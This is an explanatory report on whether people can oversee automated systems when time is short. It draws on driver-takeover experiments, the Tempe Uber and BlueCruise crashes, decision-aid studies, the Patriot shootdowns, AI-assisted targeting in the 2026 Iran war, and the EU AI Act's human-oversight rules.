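time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The prediction could use what the driver is doing, where she is looking, whether her hands are free and how much traffic there is. The buffer gives her time to complete the manoeuvre after she takes over, and some protection if the prediction is wrong. In one experiment, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the limit the researchers set.

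Suppose the car predicts that a driver watching an empty road will need 2 seconds to take over, and that one texting in heavy traffic will need 5. With a 4-second buffer, it would give the first driver 6 seconds and the second 9. A fixed budget of 7 seconds would leave the second driver only 2 seconds after taking over. She may need even more than 9, because whatever slows her takeover probably also makes the manoeuvre harder.

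Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, but they don't seem to use up all the extra time. In an experiment with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, average takeover times were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. The longest budget gave drivers 12 more seconds than the shortest, and they took only about one second longer to take over.

Sensor range is a harder limit. If the car can detect the lorry only 200 metres away, then at 30 m/s it can give the driver at most 6.7 seconds' warning, even if she needs more. It could slow down as soon as it detected that she was texting, since at 20 m/s the same 200 metres would last 10 seconds. Or it could prohibit handheld phone use on roads where she might have to take over quickly, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

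A prediction of how long drivers need to take over will be wrong for some people. The worst errors will be underestimates, because a few drivers take much longer than most. A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all, so the car also needs a way to stop safely on its own.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

A Level 2 car can't issue a takeover request for a problem it hasn't detected. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments, with 106 people, on what drivers do in that situation. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car for 30 minutes and then had to steer or brake to avoid an object in their lane. Twenty-one of these drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

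*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up in more detail and analyses what the 76 drivers did. On a rural test road in Sweden, they sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat secretly played the part of a highly reliable automated system. The researchers had told the participants that they were responsible for supervising the system and that it might not handle hazards such as potholes or objects in the lane. Sixty of them had classroom training on this. Participants who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

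The object was either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds away. The car in front then hid it, and swerved out of the lane when the object was about 3 seconds ahead. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often (9 of 30) as those who didn't have to (12 of 46). The crash rate was also about the same whether the object was the car (8 of 30) or the bag (13 of 46).

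All 55 drivers who avoided the object had started steering by the time it was a second away. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and about a third never put their hands on the wheel.

Trust was much better at separating the drivers who crashed from those who did not. After the test, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 30 with low trust did. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But high-trust drivers typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers.

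The outcome may have influenced these ratings, because drivers gave them afterwards. A driver who has just hit a car in plain view might well explain the crash by saying she trusted the automation. Late steering is better evidence because the researchers could see it on video, but it doesn't show why the drivers waited.

#### Did they have situation awareness?

The drivers who crashed had perceived the object, so they had the most important part of level 1. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they hadn't realised they needed to act or had realised too late. They failed at level 2 because they didn't understand what the object meant for them, and at level 3 because they predicted the car would avoid it.

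These drivers were wrong about the automation, which is part of the situation, so their awareness was wrong. They aren't examples of people who understood everything and still failed. Anyone who judged their awareness by where they looked would have missed this. Manzey's students similarly opened every reading and still accepted a false diagnosis.

The drivers' mistake is odd, because the researchers had told them about exactly this kind of problem. They may have remembered the instruction and still expected the car to steer, because it had handled everything for half an hour. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to act let an object loom larger before they respond. Expectation can't be the whole explanation, though, because 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

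In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021), Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin saw something similar in the United States. When a vehicle in front moved away and revealed a slow one, several drivers left the braking to the adaptive cruise control. The researchers had trained some of the 96 participants to expect more from the automation than the rest did. Those drivers took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, but they responded to the surprise no more slowly. After the surprise, participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, although their stated trust in the car didn't fall significantly.

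It may be possible to identify at-risk drivers in advance. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the Swedish participants. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road ahead too little, fix their gaze on a narrow part of it, or respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm combining these signs identified the drivers who crashed very well, but it needs testing on new drivers because signs chosen to fit these 54 people may fit others less well.

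### Looking in time, acting late

The study of Swedish drivers didn't compare them with people driving manually. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, using 48 drivers in a simulator. Each drove through a town four times, by day and after dark, with and without automation. They met pedestrians walking towards the road and oncoming cars about to turn across their path. Some of these became real hazards and others stopped. The researchers told the drivers that the automation couldn't detect any of these pedestrians or cars.

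Eye tracking showed no reliable difference in when drivers first looked at the hazards with and without automation, except that they noticed one pedestrian, who stopped at the roadside, earlier with automation. But they braked or steered later with automation for all three real hazards. The table gives the average time of the first braking or steering, relative to the moment the hazard became real.

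| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising, hands off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 seconds before | 0.39 seconds after | 0.97 seconds |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car turning | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 1.05 seconds |

People driving manually acted on what pedestrians might do, while those supervising the automated car tended to wait until the pedestrians did it. The pedestrian from the left stepped out when the car was two seconds away. On average, manual drivers had already responded by then, while supervisors responded about 0.4 seconds after the pedestrian stepped out. Manual drivers were also more likely to respond to pedestrians who then stopped.

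After dark, drivers took almost half a second longer to notice the pedestrian from the left, but they weren't measurably slower to respond to any of the real hazards.

Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have expected the car to respond despite the instructions, or may have needed time to get their hands to the wheel. The second explanation fits poorly with the Swedish experiments, where drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier. A third possibility is that drivers were reluctant to switch off the automation, because the researchers had asked them to keep it on as much as possible and braking or steering switched it off. A manual driver loses nothing by slowing for a pedestrian who may not cross, but these drivers had a reason to wait until they were sure. Drivers on real roads may feel a weaker form of this reluctance if they have to switch the system back on after braking.

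### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
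| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects her, and the system reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2–2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | System classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | System again classifies her as an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | System classifies her as a bicycle fully in the lane and recognises an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second |
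| About 1 | Operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the system begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Operator takes the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Operator brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. Its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard, and they relied on the operator to deal with emergencies.

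The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. At 44 mph, the car needed to start braking hard about 1.3 seconds before impact to stop in time. She looked up too late to stop it, and the alert came 0.8 seconds after she looked up. No takeover time in the research is short enough for such an alert to be useful.

An alert when the radar first detected Herzberg would have left more than four seconds to begin braking. That is longer than the average takeover time, though some drivers take longer. But to give a useful alert that early, the system would also have had to react to every other object it identified with as little certainty.

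The NTSB concluded that an operator who was paying attention would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her more slowly. The word "probably" seems right, because more than a quarter of the Swedish drivers hit an object they were watching. A trained operator in a prototype should expect less of the car than those drivers did, but this operator had driven the route many times without a crash.

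The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their tendency to rely on the automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

### Hands-free cars on public roads

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes that closely resemble the Swedish test. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. In San Antonio in February 2024, and in Philadelphia eight days later, a vehicle ahead swerved around a stationary one, which the Ford then hit at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The crashes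 killed three people.

Unlike most of the Swedish drivers, these two had probably not been watching the road. The NTSB found that the driver in San Antonio was distracted by the car's infotainment screen. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired and had probably been using a phone. She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit through roadworks. The NTSB blamed the speeding partly on Ford, which had let the automation run at that speed.

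Ford's cars use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. But a brief glance ahead reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could keep looking away with only short glances at the road in between. The camera also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB wants such systems to assess glances over a longer period, which is close to what Tivesten's algorithm does.

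Better cameras would help with drivers who fail to look, but would do less for a driver who is looking at a stationary car and expects her own car to stop. The Fords' collision avoidance systems probably couldn't have handled a stationary vehicle at that speed in the dark, although a recent federal standard covers such conditions. The board also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking.

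The NTSB asked for federal performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction and automatic recording of crash data. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order them. NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise open when the findings came out, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously. It also plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028, ArcaMax reports. Such a system would let drivers stop watching the road, so Ford would have to make sure they had enough time to take over.

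### Who gets the blame

The operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

The public also tends to blame the driver. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people one of five short stories about a crash. In every story, an automated car drove well for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and she failed to. Depending on the story, she had been paying attention, had chosen to do something else such as reading the news, or had let her mind wander.

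People rated how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were for a crash, from 0 to 100. The car scored about 65 points lower than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. People recognised that a distracted driver knew less about the situation and was less able to prevent the crash, but they still gave her about 10 points more blame than an attentive driver, and they didn't blame the manufacturer more.

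Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable because they believe blame should depend on how far a person could have prevented the harm. One can object that a driver who reads the news has made herself less able to respond, and deserves blame for that decision even if she could do nothing by the time of the alert. The same argument would apply to the operator in Tempe. It is much weaker for a driver whose mind wandered while she watched an empty road, since people don't choose to let their minds wander and supervising a reliable machine makes it more likely. Yet participants blamed her about as much as the driver who chose to read.

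## Checking a machine's advice when time is short

A person who uses a decision aid can't tell good advice from bad unless she knows something about the situation herself, and finding out takes time. This makes her job harder than it looks, even though she only has to accept or reject the aid's advice and so seems to have an easier job than a driver taking back control.

Suppose the car at the junction advises its driver to go. She can pull out at once, or spend three seconds looking both ways first. She has time to look if the gap in traffic will last ten seconds, but if it will close in two, she can only trust the car or wait for another gap. If she goes without looking, her approval makes the decision no more reliable than the car's advice alone.

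Advice can also arrive faster than a person can check it. An analyst who gets 60 recommendations an hour and needs three minutes to check each one can check only 20. She has to accept or reject the other 40 without checking them, and if her superiors expect a reason for every rejection, she will probably accept them.

A person who is still checking the machine's advice when time runs out approves the action by default if the system acts unless stopped, and refuses it by default if the system waits for consent. Refusal is the safer default only where doing nothing does little harm.

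### Twelve seconds to choose a vehicle

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested whether it helps to show people more of an aid's reasoning. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting the aid's choice, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes a version of the task in which each mission offers two vehicles that differ in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The importance of each factor varies by mission, and rain or other conditions along the route can change the figures. With low transparency, people see how the aid weighed the three factors. With high transparency, they also see which conditions it took into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

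With 12 seconds instead of 25, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. In a later summary, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) adds that people with less time also caught fewer of the aid's errors. Higher transparency made people more accurate, but it didn't remove the harmful effects of time pressure. An explanation is one more thing to read, and people in a hurry may not take it in.

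According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment mainly helped people accept correct advice, and helped them less in rejecting incorrect advice. This limits its value when the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps, but that in some studies it had no benefit or made people less accurate by making them more willing to agree with the advice.

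Two variations on the idea have done no better. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some of them also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, so they gained nothing overall. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much explanation to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed amount.

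### When hurrying people helps

Some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people used an aid to look for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable.

An earlier experiment by Stephen Rice and David Keller shows how hurry could help. According to the summary in Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People in a hurry followed it and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Hurry helped less when the targets were easy, presumably because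 people can find them without help.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey found no such benefit in 2020, when people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons in 4.5 or 9 seconds. In one of their two experiments, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, and time pressure hurt their performance as much as that of people working alone. In the other, the advice came after people had inspected the bag, and time pressure hurt only those without an aid. In both, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

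A follow-up shows why hurried people might do well to follow a machine's advice. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to screen each bag. The novices used a mouse to uncover the image a piece at a time, and for half the bags they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. People with 10 seconds were right 90.4% of the time and people with 5 seconds 83.7%, but the hurried group relied on the aid no more than the other group did.

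That may have been a mistake. Of every 60 bags, 30 held a gun or knife. The aid missed one of those weapons, or about 3%, and raised false alarms on eight of the harmless bags. People missed roughly 6% of weapons when they had 10 seconds and roughly 15% when they had 5 seconds. If the hurried group had always followed the aid, they would have missed far fewer weapons but stopped 27% of the harmless bags instead of about 17%.

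Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found more reliance because their participants were under much heavier time pressure. They also point out that their own aid was only moderately reliable and their task fairly easy.

### Reliability and the cost of a rare error

These results are easier to reconcile with a numerical example. Suppose a careful check catches 80% of an aid's wrong advice and rejects 5% of its right advice, while a hurried check catches 40% and rejects 15%. The table shows the share of decisions that are correct.

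| Aid's reliability | Accepting everything | Careful check | Hurried check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| 75% | 75% | 91% | 74% |

With the 95% reliable aid, people do best by accepting all its advice, so time pressure can help if it stops them from second-guessing good advice. With the 75% reliable aid, a person gets 91% right if she has time to check carefully, but only 75% if a deadline makes her accept everything. Rushing the check is no better than accepting everything.

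But the table treats all mistakes as equally bad, and in practice they rarely are. A screener who wrongly rejects a "no threat" message wastes a few minutes on somebody's suitcase, and one who wrongly accepts it may let a gun onto an aircraft. If *r* is the aid's reliability, *q* the share of wrong advice that a check catches and *w* the share of right advice that it mistakenly rejects, checking does less harm than accepting everything when

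harm of accepting wrong advice / harm of rejecting right advice > *rw* / ((1 − *r*)*q*)

For the 95% reliable aid, the right-hand side is 1.2 for a careful check and 7.1 for a hurried one. If accepting wrong advice is 100 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, even a hurried check is well worth making. Over 100 pieces of advice, accepting everything leads to 500 units of harm, compared with 314 for a hurried check and 105 for a careful one.

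An aid's reliability alone isn't enough to judge whether it is safe to follow under time pressure. Most of the experiments whose results favoured hurrying counted a missed target much like any other error.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer rejected more of the wrong AI advice, but also more of the right advice. But they chose how long to take, so they may have spent longest on the cases they already doubted.

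### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system whose computer tracks objects in the air, classifies them and can recommend or carry out an attack. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer. The crew believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

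Waiting would have been a good check, but a real missile could have killed them while they waited. They also had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they had an incomplete picture of the airspace, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's identification equipment and the lack of shared awareness between air-defence units. It also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but in Iraq there were only nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

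If the software misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real attacks, so almost a third of its reports would be wrong. A crew trained to expect mostly missiles would have no reason to suspect this. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

In the F/A-18 case, the crew may not have decided to fire. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew received an order to make their launchers ready without realising that the system was in an automatic mode, and it fired by itself.

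### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they did so with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System software. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets and weapons. It includes Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

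A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. People had longer than that to check each one, since many of them worked at once and could have prepared some targets before the war. But at half an hour per target, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, enough to keep 21 people busy around the clock. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

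On the first day, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Military Times reports at least 168 deaths.

In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon's internal investigation, citing officials involved in it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account that the school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that some staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it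 to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

If this account is right, the staff were wrong about both the site and what their software would do for them. A few more minutes with the same database entry might not have helped, and neither would a full explanation of Maven's reasoning, because the reasoning started from a false record. Somebody had to check other sources, such as the school's own website or the satellite images that showed a wall between the school and the compound. Such checks take longer than reading a recommendation, so people in a hurry are likely to skip them.

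Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake, Hindustan Times reported. A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame for giving Maven outdated information.

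None of these statements rules out over-reliance. The software may have worked as its makers intended while its users relied on it for a check it was never meant to perform.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked it whether Maven was used to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also not publicly known how long anyone spent checking this target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which the US denies.

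#### Feeling less responsible

Salatino and colleagues studied similar decisions with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The participants played drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions, but they reported no effect of either time pressure or the AI on how often participants attacked.

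People did feel less responsible when they had AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4. Salatino and colleagues see this as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on machines, but people can feel less responsible for a decision without making a different one. The effect of time pressure is also very small.

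### Doctors and programmers in a hurry

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, often have to estimate what share of the cells in an image are cancerous. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff did this for 20 images, and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. For half the images, they had a 10-second countdown.

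The AI made them more accurate. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also measured reliance as

distance moved from first estimate / (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

Someone who first answered 20%, saw the AI's answer of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, so people relied on the AI a little more when they were hurried.

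In 38 of 560 cases (7%), someone first placed a sample on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, then changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 without. Mistakes made with the countdown were larger, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19, but Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test the difference properly. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so in some of the 38 cases people may just have given a different answer a fortnight later, regardless of the AI's advice.

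There is less evidence about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running a program, and may ask for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people approving one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that when time was short, they cared more about finishing the task than understanding how the agent had done it.

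These are people's own accounts, so they don't show how many errors people missed. *Looks Fine to Me* also found that people adjusted their checking to the stakes and to their confidence in the AI, which can be sensible. A controlled test would give people a deadline and plant errors in the agent's work. *Offloading Score* (2026) did part of this by giving 40 people either one hour or four to build web applications with AI tools. But it was designed to validate a new measure of reliance, and it assumed that people with less time would rely on AI more.

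### What the law asks of the person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that screen job applicants or help to diagnose patients. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

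Article 14 sets no minimum time for these measures, and the experiments suggest that whether they work can depend on how much time people have. Tatasciore and Loft's participants could reject any recommendation, yet they used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. Explanations helped them interpret the advice but didn't make up for the lost time. Warnings about over-reliance may not help much either, since the Swedish drivers had heard that their car might not handle an object in the lane, and 28% of them still hit one.

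A regulator could read a time requirement into the word "effectively", because Article 14 also says that oversight must suit the system's risks and context of use. A company could then show that its overseers have enough time by planting wrong advice among real cases, at the normal pace of work, and counting how much of it they reject.

The maker doesn't control that pace, however. A company may design an excellent display for pathologists, but a hospital may give them so many samples that they have ten seconds for each. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

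For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches will get past both. But if both compare the same blurred image with the same out-of-date photograph, the second person may well repeat the first one's mistake. A second reviewer at Minab who consulted only the targeting database would have had the same problem.

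The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to Maven in a war or to the Patriot. The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgement. The crew who shot down the Tornado might have met this standard, since they themselves decided to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and almost no information that could have shown them the computer was wrong.
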